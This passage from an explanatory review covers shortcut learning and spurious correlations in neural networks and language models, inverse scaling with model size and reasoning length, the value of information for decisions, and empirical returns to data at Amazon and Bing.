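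That result depends on how the spurious feature relates to the label. Bombari and Mondelli assume that it adds no information once the core feature is known, so a model with enough data doesn't need it. In the 2020 analysis, the core feature is noisy, and the spurious feature would improve predictions on familiar data no matter how many examples the model had seen. A distant, blurred gull is closer to the 2020 case, because the water behind it helps to identify it. The formula for C also assumes Gaussian inputs and labels that depend linearly on the core features.

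### Which feature a network learns first

Neither analysis covers a network that learns its own features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses such a network with a single hidden layer. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither value predicts the label alone, so the network has to combine them. The third value is the shortcut, which matches the label in all but a fraction q of the examples.

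The network learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each batch of new examples. It learns the shortcut faster at first because a single value already correlates with the label. Once the network classifies the majority confidently, those examples contribute almost no loss, and the exceptions are too rare to compensate, so the network almost stops learning the core feature.

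LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the exceptions after about as many steps as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut. The proof requires q to shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer.

If q, the share of examples that are exceptions, stays constant, the core feature may eventually overtake the shortcut. In a simplified calculation for one neuron, the core feature grows at a rate of 2q(1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/q). That rate is 0.28 when 5% of examples are exceptions, 0.09 at 1% and 0.014 at 0.1%. In simulations with enough exceptions, some neurons learned XOR while others kept the shortcut. Every batch contains new examples, so longer training here also means more data. More data of the same composition can therefore help if exceptions are not too rare.

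The theorem applies to a wide range of network widths but doesn't show whether wider networks learn XOR sooner.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) explains why a shortcut can keep its influence after training ends. Lim and colleagues analysed linear networks trained on clusters of similar examples. If the clusters' centres lie in perpendicular directions, each at distance 1 from the origin, the final weight on a cluster's direction has size π/(v + π), where π is the cluster's share of the data and v is the variance within clusters.

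With a variance of 1, a cluster with 47.5% of the examples gets a weight of 0.32 and one with 2.5% gets 0.02. With a variance of 0.001, the weights are almost equal, at 1.00 and 0.96. The larger cluster's influence therefore depends on how much its members vary. Lim and colleagues also showed that shortcuts can dominate even when training limits the classifier's margin, which is how far its scores lie on the correct side of zero. The preference for a large margin, which explains the result in the 2020 linear model, is therefore not the only cause of shortcut reliance.

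### A spurious pattern in a prompt

A language model can also pick up a shortcut from its prompt, the text it receives before answering. Prompts often include a few solved examples to show what the user wants, and these examples can contain misleading patterns, as training data can.

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks, chosen from 99 entries. In one of them, Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a person was right to accept a bet. The prompt gives ten solved examples in which good bets always win and bad bets always lose, followed by a question that breaks this pattern. In one such question, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he wins. Accepting was a mistake because the bet was worth −$46.70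 on average, but a model using the shortcut "he won, so he was right" would answer that David chose correctly.

Small models guessed roughly at random. Beyond about 10^22 arithmetic operations in training, accuracy fell below chance because the models could detect the pattern in the examples but still didn't calculate the value of the bet.

The trend reversed in models that were larger still. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the same task. Accuracy was 46.7% with 1 billion parameters, 20.0% with 8 billion, 44.8% with 62 billion and 88.3% with 540 billion. McKenzie and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4 also performed well.

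Wei and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that such tasks contain an easier "distractor task", which here is judging a bet by its outcome. In their explanation, a small model can do neither task, a medium-sized one does the distractor task, and a large one can ignore the distractor and do the real task. If they are right, larger models can seem better or worse depending on which sizes a researcher compares. Someone who tested only the two smallest PaLM models would have concluded that size made the problem worse.

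With the largest PaLM model included, performance still declined with size on four of the 11 tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one. Some of the recoveries were weak. On questions containing "not", such as "A beagle is not a type of ___?", the largest model still scored lower than the smallest (40.0% versus 43.7%). The contest selected tasks because larger models did badly on them, so the results don't show how common such declines are.

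### Fixed sentence patterns

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, planted a shortcut in data they used to further train OLMo-2 language models of three sizes. They took facts from Wikipedia in four subject areas, such as places and creative works, and wrote different kinds of fact in different sentence patterns, defined by the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. They then tested the models on facts written in the usual pattern or in a pattern from another subject area.

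| Parameters | Usual pattern | Pattern from another area | Drop (points) | Usual area, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 42% | 51 | 53% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% | 41 | 75% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% | 54 | 84% |

The drop showed no trend with model size. Larger models handled rewording within a subject area much better, so an ordinary test with reworded questions would have made it look as if increasing model size was solving the problem.

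The models also stayed at least 90% accurate when the researchers replaced key words with their opposites but kept the sentence pattern. For example, a model might still answer "France" when asked "Where is Paris undefined?" It could do this by remembering that Paris and France belong together, but memory alone would not explain why accuracy fell so much when only the sentence pattern changed.

The planted link between sentence pattern and subject was much more regular than such links are in ordinary text, but Shaib and colleagues report signs of a similar link in models they had not trained, including GPT-4o.

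*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) found that early models often avoided questions, while larger models with more training to follow instructions more often gave plausible but wrong answers. The newer models still made mistakes even on questions that people find easy. The study is weak evidence about whether size increases reliance on spurious correlations, because it did not test for shortcuts and the models differed in both size and instruction training.

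### Longer reasoning

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer written reasoning makes a model's answers worse. In one set-up they told the model how much to reason, and in the other they collected five answers to each question and compared those with shorter reasoning to those with longer reasoning.

One task was to predict 500 students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study correlated with grades at 0.73, much more strongly than sleep or stress did. Without examples to learn from, Claude Opus 4 relied mostly on study hours when it answered immediately. The more it reasoned, the more weight it gave to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse.

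When told to reason for longer, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse, Qwen3-32B improved, and several others showed no clear trend. Giving the models eight or 16 students with known grades largely removed the problem. These errors also differ from shortcuts learned from a dataset, because sleep and stress had little connection with the grades in this dataset. The models seem to have reached a plausible but wrong assumption by reasoning.

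A second task tests for something closer to a learned shortcut. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that resemble famous puzzles. In one, there is a 50.7% chance that two of the n people in a room share a birthday, and the model has to say how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but models often recognised the birthday paradox and began a complicated calculation. OpenAI's o3 became more accurate when the researchers added irrelevant sentences, apparently because these made the famous puzzle harder to recognise.

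Irrelevant text lowered accuracy in a simpler test. The models read that someone has two pieces of fruit, such as an apple and an orange, followed by up to five distracting statements about probability, and then had to count the fruit. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was about 70% for its shortest answers and 30% for its longest.

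Comparing short and long answers can't show that length caused the errors, because a model may write more when it has already gone wrong. DeepSeek-R1's large drop did not appear when the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves. Claude Opus 4's decline appeared in both set-ups, so it is better evidence that extra reasoning was harmful.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) similarly compares five answers per question. Without distractors, longer answers were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on two others. With the most harmful type of distractor, longer answers were less accurate on all four benchmarks for every model tested. This result has the same weakness, since each model determined its own reasoning length.

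Longer reasoning can have different effects from larger model size. Gema and colleagues found that longer reasoning caused very little decline on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks they tested, and that accuracy on standard arithmetic problems stayed high.

### Separating size, pretraining and reasoning

Of the experiments on real data, the CelebA test comes closest to isolating the effect of size, because only the network's width changed. The largest networks did worse on rare groups under reweighting and better when the groups were balanced. Increasing size alone could therefore help or hurt, even on one dataset.

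Larger language models often get more pretraining too. The smallest PaLM model was trained on 40 billion tokens and the other three on 780 billion, so the fall from 46.7% to 20.0% on Hindsight Neglect may partly reflect the extra data. The rise from 20.0% to 88.3% is clearer evidence about the effect of size, because those models were trained on the same amount of data, although a larger model also uses more compute on each token.

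DeepMind's largest Gopher model has 280 billion parameters and its largest Chinchilla model has 70 billion, but Chinchilla trained on about four times as many tokens, so the two used nearly the same compute. In both model families, larger models did much worse on Hindsight Neglect than smaller ones. This suggests that the decline depended on how capable a model had become, whether through more parameters or more data.

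Wei and colleagues also tested the effect of reasoning separately from that of model size. They added one more solved example to the Hindsight Neglect prompt, either with only its answer or with the steps that led to it. The version with steps encouraged the model to write out its own.

| PaLM parameters | Extra example with answer only | Extra example with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 14.0% | 56.5% |
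| 62 billion | 61.3% | 90.8% |
| 540 billion | 86.7% | 97.1% |

The 62-billion-parameter model with reasoning did better than a model almost nine times its size without reasoning. The extra example may have helped partly by showing that the value of a bet matters more than its outcome, a point few users would think to explain. If a large reasoning model resists a shortcut, a developer can test whether size or reasoning made the difference by running the same model with reasoning switched off and a smaller model from the same family with reasoning on.

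## When better predictions lead to better decisions

The experiments on model size scored predictions, but people usually want a prediction because they have something to decide. A prediction's decision value can be written exactly, as the expected outcome of the best action with the prediction minus that of the best action without it:

decision value = E[max_a E(u(a, θ) | s)] − max_a E[u(a, θ)]

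Here θ is the unknown fact, s is the prediction, a is an action, and u(a, θ) measures how well that action turns out.

If the predicted probabilities are correct, the decision value is never negative, because the user can always ignore the prediction. But a model that relies on a shortcut can give wrong probabilities in a new setting, and acting on them can be worse than having no prediction.

### When each observation helps a little

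Suppose the warden of the bird reserve must use a sluice to set the lake's water level before the nesting season. The damage is the square of the difference between the chosen level and the best one. Before collecting any data, the warden's uncertainty about the best level has a variance of 1. Each survey measurement has a noise variance of 4.

Precision is one divided by variance. When uncertainty is bell-shaped, Bayes' rule combines the prior and the measurements by adding their precisions. Here the prior has precision 1 and each measurement has precision 1/4, so after n measurements the precision is 1 + n/4 and the expected squared error is 1/(1 + n/4).

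| Measurements | Expected squared error | Extra measurements for the latest halving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 8 |
| 28 | 0.125 | 16 |

The damage equals the squared error, so the decision value is 1 minus the squared error. The first measurement adds 0.2 to the decision value and the thirteenth adds about 0.015. Returns diminish from the start, but every measurement has some value because it moves the sluice a little.

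### When a prediction has to cross a cut-off

Many decisions have only a few options. Suppose waterbirds nest at 100 of 1,000 lakeside sites, and a warden must decide which paths to close. Closing a path needlessly is as bad as leaving one open beside a nest, so the warden closes a path when the probability of nesting exceeds 50%. A camera check is correct 70% of the time, and errors are independent between checks.

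Each positive check multiplies the odds of nesting by 0.7/0.3. One positive check raises the probability from 10% to 21%, two raise it to 38%, and three raise it to 59%. The table shows what happens when the warden makes the same number of checks at every site.

| Checks per site | Squared error of the probabilities | Wrong decisions per 1,000 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.090 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.084 | 100 |
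| 2 | 0.077 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.070 | 90 |
| 5 | 0.057 | 75 |
| 10 | 0.034 | 45 |

The first two checks make the predictions more accurate but don't improve the warden's decisions, because no site can reach 50%. With three checks, the warden closes about 59 paths. About 34 of them have nests and 24 do not (figures are rounded), so the warden makes about ten fewer mistakes overall.

A shortcut can turn this gain into a loss. Suppose the camera's software reports waterbirds whenever the image contains a certain kind of shoreline. Each check is still right at 70% of sites, but repeated checks at one site always agree. A warden who assumes that the errors are independent will calculate a probability of 59% after three positive checks, when the true figure is still 21%. The warden then closes 340 paths, 270 of them needlessly, and misses 30 nests. This makes 300 wrong decisions, compared with 100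 without any cameras. Further checks would make the warden more confident without correcting any of these errors.

### The Radner–Stiglitz result

In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz gave general conditions under which the first small amount of information is worth nothing. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, restate their theorem and extend it. The original version has a finite number of possible facts and signals, and a dial that runs from no information to more. It requires two conditions:

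- The probability of each signal changes smoothly as the dial leaves zero.
- Some best decision rule also changes continuously there, and at zero it prescribes the same action whatever the signal.

The marginal value of information is then zero when the decision-maker has none. If more information eventually helps, its marginal value must rise above zero, so returns increase over some range.

The proof relies on probabilities adding up to 1. Just above zero, the user still takes almost the same action, a₀, and changing it slightly brings no first-order gain because it was already the best choice. Changes in how often each signal appears bring no first-order gain either, because they cancel out for any given fact and a₀ has the same payoff whichever signal appears.

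The result implies that if information has a constant price per unit, nobody buys a small amount, and demand jumps from zero to a large quantity once the price falls far enough.

The conditions can fail in ordinary cases. If the warden began with a 50% chance of nesting at each site, the two actions would be tied, and even a check with 51% accuracy would reduce the mistakes from 500 to 490 per 1,000 sites. The conditions also fail for a camera that rarely photographs a nest but never reports one falsely. If it detects 1% of nests, it prevents one of the original 100 mistakes, because a report from a site raises the probability of a nest there from 10% to 100%.

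*A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) gives a condition under which the marginal value of information, starting from none, is zero for every user. The condition depends only on the information, not on the user's preferences. When it fails, the first small amount of information is valuable for at least one possible decision.

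Whether returns diminish also depends on how information is measured. In the sluice example, the decision value is n/(n + 4), where n is the number of observations, so each observation adds less than the one before. The decision value also equals r², where r is the correlation between the warden's estimate and the best level, so equal increases in r add progressively more. Raising r from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.01, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.11. A claim about increasing or diminishing returns therefore means little unless it states the unit of information.

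Returns don't necessarily diminish when information is measured by the number of observations, either. Chade and Schlee give an example with a simple quadratic payoff in which each additional observation adds more value than the one before. They also cite Moscarini and Smith's result that the marginal value of independent observations eventually falls.

In *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, Whitmeyer (2024) measures the amount of information by how far it is expected to move the user's beliefs. If the user receives the most useful information of each amount, the first unit has a positive value and each additional unit is worth no more than the one before. If the user receives the least useful information of each amount, the first unit is worthless for almost any starting belief.

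The warden's 1,000 camera checks prevent no mistakes if the warden makes one at each of 1,000 sites, but they prevent five or six if the warden makes ten at each of 100 sites. Early data may therefore seem worthless only because the user has spread them too thinly.

### The dispute over returns to data

Economists disagree about whether a company's returns to data diminish from the start. Part of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "more data".

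Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026) argue in *A Model of the Data Economy* that returns to data can increase at first but diminish in the long run. In their model, each company uses data to predict the best way to make its product, and quality falls with the square of the prediction error. As in the sluice example, each data point adds to the precision of the forecast.

The increasing returns come from a feedback loop. Better forecasts improve the product, which makes it profitable to produce more. The additional sales generate more data, which improves the forecasts again. A company with little data may sell at a loss, or give its product away, to start this loop.

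Farboodi and Veldkamp prove that the loop can accelerate growth for a single small company that enters an economy where all the others have already reached a steady state. The proof requires that output respond fairly weakly to capital, that expanding the use of data be cheap enough, and that the price of the product be high enough. It also uses a linear formula for quality and limits the curvature of the value of additional data. For other values of the model's parameters, returns diminish from the start.

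In the long run, forecasts can improve only so far, because errors cannot fall below zero and some events are random, so no data can predict them. Data alone could sustain growth only if perfect forecasts made output infinite and nothing relevant were random. Farboodi and Veldkamp make an exception for data used in research, which can lead to lasting improvements in technology.

Old data also lose value as the target changes. In the model, a stock of precision Ω loses a fraction 1 − 1/(ρ² + σ²Ω) each period, where ρ measures how persistent the target is and σ² is the variance of its random changes. Suppose ρ = 1, σ² = 0.1 and each observation has a noise variance of 4. Keeping the precision at 1 then takes about 0.36 new observations per period, while keeping it at 10 takes 20, about 55 times as many.

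In *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (2023), Hagiu and Wright also model feedback, but they focus on which company wins when competing products improve with customer data. A company may pool what it learns from different customers, or learn from one customer's repeated use and improve the product for that person. Its advantage depends on the shape of the learning curves, how much data each company starts with, and what customers expect. A data lead can therefore matter commercially even when each additional record improves the product less than the one before.

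Schaefer (2025), in *When Should we Expect Non-Decreasing Returns from Data in Prediction Tasks?*, gives a reason why returns from data could increase without a feedback loop. He accepts that adding observations has diminishing returns, but examines what happens when a company adds variables, meaning new facts about each user.

His theorem assumes that all the variables follow bell curves and that the correlations between them are independent random draws with an average of zero. The expected share of variation that k variables explain, R²_k, is then

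E[R²_k] = k·v·E[1/(1 − R²_(k−1))]

where v is the variance of the correlations. The last factor grows with k, so the explained share rises faster and faster. With v = 0.01, and ignoring differences between draws, the first ten variables explain about 11% of the variation and the next ten add about 15 percentage points. One way to understand this is that a new variable predicts the target and also helps to remove noise from the variables already in use.

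If the variables tend to correlate positively, they carry some of the same information. In Schaefer's simulations, returns in this case usually diminish at first, then increase once the model has accounted for what the variables share. If all the correlations are nearly identical, returns diminish throughout.

The theorem's main weakness is that it assumes the company knows every correlation exactly, which would take unlimited rows. With few rows, new columns also bring many chance correlations. Schaefer also assumes that variables arrive in random order. A company that could collect the most informative variables first might see diminishing returns instead.

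Schaefer tested the idea on a million film ratings from 6,040 users. He trained a recommendation algorithm on increasing numbers of films, from 100 to 2,000, each with at least 100 ratings, and repeated this for 1,000 random orderings of the data. The error on held-out ratings fell slowly at first and then faster. The test cannot fully separate the effect of more columns from that of more rows, because the total number of ratings grew faster than the number of films. Schaefer shows that the usual square-root rule for sampling error would not produce the acceleration, but the extra ratings could still have contributed in other ways.

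These theories are compatible, because a company can have diminishing returns to each record, increasing returns to each new fact about a user, and a feedback loop that brings in more of both. None of the theories shows that the resulting predictions will change a particular decision.

### Which data are enough for a decision

In *What Data Enables Optimal Decisions?*, Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues (2025) ask which data a decision requires. They study linear optimisation, in which a user chooses a plan x to minimise a total cost c·x within fixed constraints. The user knows only a range of possible values for the costs c. Each measurement reveals the cost of one item or of a combination of items.

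Under their theorem, a dataset is sufficient if it reveals the difference in cost between any two plans that could turn out to be best. (The theorem assumes that the range of possible costs is convex, with no gaps or dents, and excludes its boundary.) For example, suppose the cost is travel time and an ambulance can take one of two routes that cross the same bridge. The driver needs to know which of the remaining stretches is faster, but the time on the bridge doesn't matter. Predicting the bridge time perfectly would make a model more accurate without improving the choice of route.

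Bennouna and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a simulated employer who wants to hire the best 20 of 100 candidates. The employer knows each candidate's grades and years of experience, which predict the candidate's value to within some margin. An interview reveals the exact value, but the employer must decide whom to interview before holding any of the interviews.

| Uncertainty in the initial prediction | Interviews needed | Interviews needed with limits on hires per experience group |
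|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 8 | 8 |
| Second | 24 | 28 |
| Third | 31 | 43 |
| Highest | 52 | 70 |

Without the limits, the employer can reject the weakest candidates and hire the strongest without interviewing them, and needs to interview only those in the middle. The limits reduce the number of possible hiring plans, but they can increase the number of interviews because more candidates are then close to a cut-off.

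The guarantee holds only if the initial range is right. If grades predicted performance at the employer's old office but not at the new one, the best candidate might be among those the employer never interviewed. The theorem also assumes exact measurements, although Bennouna and colleagues prove that small enough errors do not change the decision. Their method finds the smallest sufficient set of interviews, but it does not show how good the hires would be with fewer interviews.

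### Prediction and capacity in public services

Public agencies often use predictions to decide who should get help. They can usually help only a fixed number of people, so a better prediction changes who gets help but not how many do.

Suppose an employment office has 1,000 jobseekers and wants to give intensive support to the 100 who would otherwise be out of work longest. The table shows what percentage of those 100 it reaches if it supports the people with the highest predicted risk. The percentages hold if predictions and outcomes follow bell curves. R² is the share of variation in outcomes that the model explains.

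| R² of the model | Reached with 100 places | Reached with 200 places |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 10% | 20% |
| 0.04 | 17% | 31% |
| 0.16 | 27% | 44% |
| 0.36 | 39% | 60% |
| 0.64 | 56% | 79% |

With an R² of 0.16, doubling the number of places raises the share reached from 27% to 44%. To reach 44% without more places, the office would need a model with an R² of about 0.44, nearly three times as high.

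The quality of the support matters too. If it works for one in five of the people it is meant for, the office with 100 places and an R² of 0.16 helps about five people. That number would rise to about eight if R² were 0.36, to about nine if the office had 200 places, and to about eleven if the support worked for two in five.

In *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), Juan Perdomo compares better prediction with other ways to improve outcomes, such as helping more people or making the help more effective. For several standard statistical models, he derives the conditions under which better prediction is worth more than helping more people.

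In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) apply the approach to finding the people in greatest need. Their prediction-access ratio compares the gain from a small increase in capacity with the gain from a small improvement in prediction. An agency can then compare this ratio with the cost of each improvement. Their case study concerns long-term unemployment in Germany. They find that better prediction is most valuable, relative to expanding capacity, when a model explains either very little of the variation or nearly all of it.

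The invented employment office shows the same pattern. With 100 places and an R² of 0.16, adding ten places (one percentage point of capacity) reaches about three times as many of the worst-off as raising R² by 0.01. Raising R² helps more only when it is below about 0.02 or above about 0.995. An office with no model may therefore benefit greatly from a crude one, and much less from refining it.

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examines nearly ten years of data on a system that Wisconsin's public schools used to predict which students would drop out. The system ranked students accurately by risk. It may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the evidence could not rule out that it had no effect.

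They also argue that schools could target help just as efficiently using only information about students' surroundings, such as their school and district. If most at-risk students attend the same few schools, helping everyone at those schools may reach them without individual predictions. Individual scores improve decisions only to the extent that they do better than this simpler policy, and that improvement can be small even when the scores are accurate.

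### Why life outcomes resist prediction

*The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) explains why more data may improve such systems only slightly. It divides prediction error into two parts. *Irreducible error* would remain even if a model made the best possible use of the available features. *Learning error* arises because the model has not found the best way to use them.

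The two parts correspond to the floor and the excess loss in the scaling law, so adding people to a dataset reduces only the learning error. Adding facts about each person can lower the floor, but it also gives the model more to learn from the same number of people. This trade-off doesn't arise in Schaefer's theorem, which assumes that the company already knows every correlation.

Suppose the employment office's model explains 15% of the variation in outcomes, and a perfect model with the same features would explain 20%. Even with an unlimited number of past cases, the office would reach only about 29% of the worst-off, up from about 26%. Adding about 20 places would achieve the same.

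New sources of data may not reduce the minimum prediction error by much either. According to *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, features in digital and administrative records may be less useful for prediction than those in surveys. For instance, a benefits office may have thousands of records about a family, but none that mention the relative who helps with homework.

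The paper studies a single task, so it labels as speculative its broader claim that low predictability will be normal for life outcomes predicted from long-running surveys. According to the paper, predictions should be better where the time horizon is short or a few numbers can summarise a person's situation, but such cases are exceptions among the life outcomes that matter for policy.

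## Measured returns to data in working systems

Few companies let outsiders measure the value of an extra year of records or an extra million users. Existing studies varied different kinds of data. Some measured only the effect on predictions, while others measured the effect on a user's clicks, an agent's actions or a company's profit.

### Amazon's sales forecasts

Amazon forecasts the weekly sales of each product up to 52 weeks ahead, and its automatic ordering systems use the results. If a forecast is too low, the product sells out, and if it is too high, Amazon may have to mark the product down. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, examined about five years of these forecasts in 36 groups of products to see whether they were more accurate when Amazon had a longer sales history for a product, and when it sold more products in the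 same category.

Their most detailed analysis covers 6,079 electronics products and nearly 500,000 forecasts made one week ahead. They counted the largest 30% of errors as big. They compared each product with itself at different ages, so products that are always hard to forecast don't distort the result. The table shows how much the probability of a big error changed, in percentage points, compared with products with at most 20 weeks of history.

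| Weeks of sales history | No adjustment for date | Adjusted for date |
|---|---|---|
| 21–58 | −5.9 | −1.7 |
| 59–99 | −9.8 | −1.9 |
| 100–148 | −16.7 | −3.1 |
| 149–199 | −26.5 | −4.7 |
| 200–278 | −34.2 | −4.7 |

The columns differ so much because products grew older during the same years in which Amazon improved its forecasting methods. The first column counts all of the improvement as an effect of longer histories. The second excludes any improvement shared by all products in a given week, although longer histories may have caused some of it. Bajari and colleagues argue that the true effect lies between the two.

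The shape of the curve is therefore also uncertain. The first column shows no sign of diminishing returns over five years, while the second levels off after about three years.

Forecasts did not generally improve when a category had more products. In electronics, big errors were 6 to 13 percentage points more common in the largest categories (more than about 10,700 products) than in the smallest, depending on the adjustment for date, but only one of the three estimates was clearly different from zero. In a few other groups, such as shoes and kitchen goods, forecasts improved at first as a category grew, then stopped improving. In most of the remaining groups, the effect was between about -15 and +15 percentage points.

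### Why more weeks helped and more products did not

Bajari and colleagues explain the difference with a standard forecasting model. After adjusting for how well a product usually sells, they write the logarithm of its demand as

α_i·F_t + β·X_it + noise

- F_t stands for influences that affect many products in week t, such as the season or a fashion.
- α_i measures how strongly product i responds to those influences.
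- X_it contains known facts about the product that week, such as its price, and β measures their effect.

Sales of other umbrellas help Amazon estimate the effect of a rainy autumn (F_t), but only a particular umbrella's own sales show how strongly it responds (α_i). With N products and T weeks of data, the error in F_t is proportional to 1/√N and the error in α_i to 1/√T. The avoidable part of the forecast error is therefore roughly proportional to 1/√N + 1/√T.

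Suppose a category has 10,000 products, each with 20 weeks of history. The sum is then 0.010 + 0.224 = 0.234. Doubling the number of products lowers it by about 1%, to 0.231, while doubling the number of weeks lowers it by 28%, to 0.168. Amazon already had many products, but only a short history for each new one.

The model predicts a very small benefit from more products, but it does not predict the harm that appeared in some groups. Bajari and colleagues suggest that a team with limited staff may have to apply one model to products with very different demand patterns. They also learned that the forecasting team did not train on all the available data and often treated a growing product range as an engineering problem. Many new products sell nothing at first, so they add little information.

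Changes in demand limit the value of both kinds of data. If only the latest M weeks are still relevant, the error cannot shrink below a level set by 1/√M, no matter how many older weeks of data Amazon has or how many products it sells.

These results are evidence against a simple version of the feedback loop in Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, in which each new product improves the forecasts and so attracts more customers. They do not rule out a loop that works through longer histories. The study has two important limits. Two of its authors worked at Amazon, and the other two did the research as Amazon contractors. The study also measured only forecasts, so the results do not show how many lost sales or markdowns the better forecasts prevented.

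### Search results for new queries

A search engine can learn from clicks. If most people who type a query ignore the first result and choose the third, the engine can move the third up. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues used Microsoft's Bing records to measure how much this learning improves results (*Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, 2026). They sampled 43,991 queries that nobody had typed into Bing during the previous year and followed every search for them over the next year. They measured improvement by the click-through rate, the share of searches in which the user clicks a result.

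Allcott and colleagues compared each query with itself as searches accumulated, because comparing common queries with rare ones would be misleading. People who type "facebook.com", a common query, know what they want, and any search engine can find it.

The people who type a query can also change over time. When a news story breaks, early searchers may click to read about it, while later ones may only want to check a date. To remove this effect, the researchers used only the changes in click-through rate that came with a change in the top result. They assumed that past searches affect clicks only by changing the results Bing shows and their order.

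They then fitted the curve

r(n) = α + β·(n^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

where r is the click-through rate after n searches, α is the starting rate and β sets the size of the gains. The shape depends on θ. If θ is 0, every search adds the same amount. As θ approaches 1, the curve becomes logarithmic, so every doubling adds the same amount. Above 1, even the gain from each doubling shrinks. The estimate was 0.95, with a standard error of 0.03, so the data are consistent with a logarithmic curve. The table applies the fitted values (β = 0.0056).

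| Searches for the query | Gain in click-through rate | Average gain per extra search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 1.4 points | 0.15 points |
| 10 to 100 | 1.6 points | 0.017 points |
| 100 to 1,000 | 1.8 points | 0.0020 points |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 2.0 points | 0.0002 points |

Each tenfold increase adds a similar amount, but it takes ten times as many searches as the one before.

Two earlier studies give similar figures. According to Allcott and colleagues, a study by He and others found a gain of about 2 points between 300 and 1,900 searches, where the fitted curve gives 1.5. Schaefer and Sapi found a gain of 3 to 5 points between one search and 5,000, where the curve gives 6.1.

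Google handles far more searches than Bing. With Google's data, Allcott and colleagues estimate, Bing's click-through rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%.

### From better results to market share

Allcott and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 2,354 desktop computer users to test whether better search results would attract users. They offered one group of Google users money, usually $10, to switch to Bing for two weeks. For some of those offered $10, a browser extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results, putting the best last.

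These participants gave Bing lower ratings, but few abandoned it. The reversal lowered Bing's market share in the group by an estimated 3.4 percentage points (standard error 2.9), so the true effect could be zero or as large as about 9 points. If users hardly react when results become much worse, a rise of 1.3 points in the click-through rate is unlikely to attract many more users.

The researchers combined both sets of results in a simulation of the US desktop market. Requiring Google to share its data with Bing left Google's share at 88.9% and made the average user better off by about one cent a year. The effect stayed small when they assumed the strongest reaction to quality that their experiment allowed.

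Other changes had much larger effects in the simulation. Bing's share rose from 11% to 24% when all users considered their choice of search engine, could switch without effort and knew how good each one was. In the experiment, a third of the Google users who accepted payment to try Bing chose to keep it afterwards. Most Google users never try Bing, so they would not notice if its results improved.

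Allcott and colleagues describe the simulation of data sharing as speculative. It takes a curve fitted to new queries, few of which ever become popular, and applies it to all queries. It also leaves out any response by Google. Microsoft and Google both have a stake in the question, and the researchers disclose that three of the five had worked at Microsoft Research and one had done litigation consulting for Google.

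### Rare queries

*How Important are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* gives stronger support to the view that a small search engine needs more data. The study varied the amount of data a small search engine used while keeping its algorithm fixed. More data about rare queries improved the results. For some types of query, the small engine's results were already about as good as Google's, and rare queries accounted for the overall difference in quality. Rare queries made up 74% of the traffic in this study. In the Bing data, at least 38.7% of searches were for queries with fewer than 100 searches.

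This suggests that more data eventually stops improving results for common queries but not for rare ones. The logarithmic curve from Bing instead predicts the same gain from doubling the data on any query. The two findings are consistent if the curve flattens for queries more popular than almost any in the Bing sample.

More data on rare queries brought positive but not increasing returns. In the Bing estimates, each extra search for an individual query helped less than the one before. A search engine could still have increasing returns overall if what it learned from one query improved its answers to others. Allcott and colleagues allowed for such learning in a separate analysis and obtained similar results.

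The studies' policy conclusions are also closer than they first appear. *How Important are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* concludes that data sharing is necessary but not sufficient to make the search market more competitive. The simulation by Allcott and colleagues suggests that sharing might not be sufficient because better results have little effect on people who never see them.

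### Deleting old search records

Another way to measure the value of data is to see what happens when a company keeps less of it. In 2008, a European Commission advisory group asked search engines to keep their logs for less time. Yahoo cut its retention period from 13 months to 3 in December 2008, and Bing cut its own from 18 months to 6 in January 2010. Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, used these changes to test whether old logs make search results more accurate.

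Chiou and Tucker used records of where British users went after leaving a search engine. A user who goes on to another search page probably did not find what they wanted, so worse results should lead to more repeat searches. To allow for seasonal changes, Chiou and Tucker compared each search engine that changed its policy with rivals that had not.

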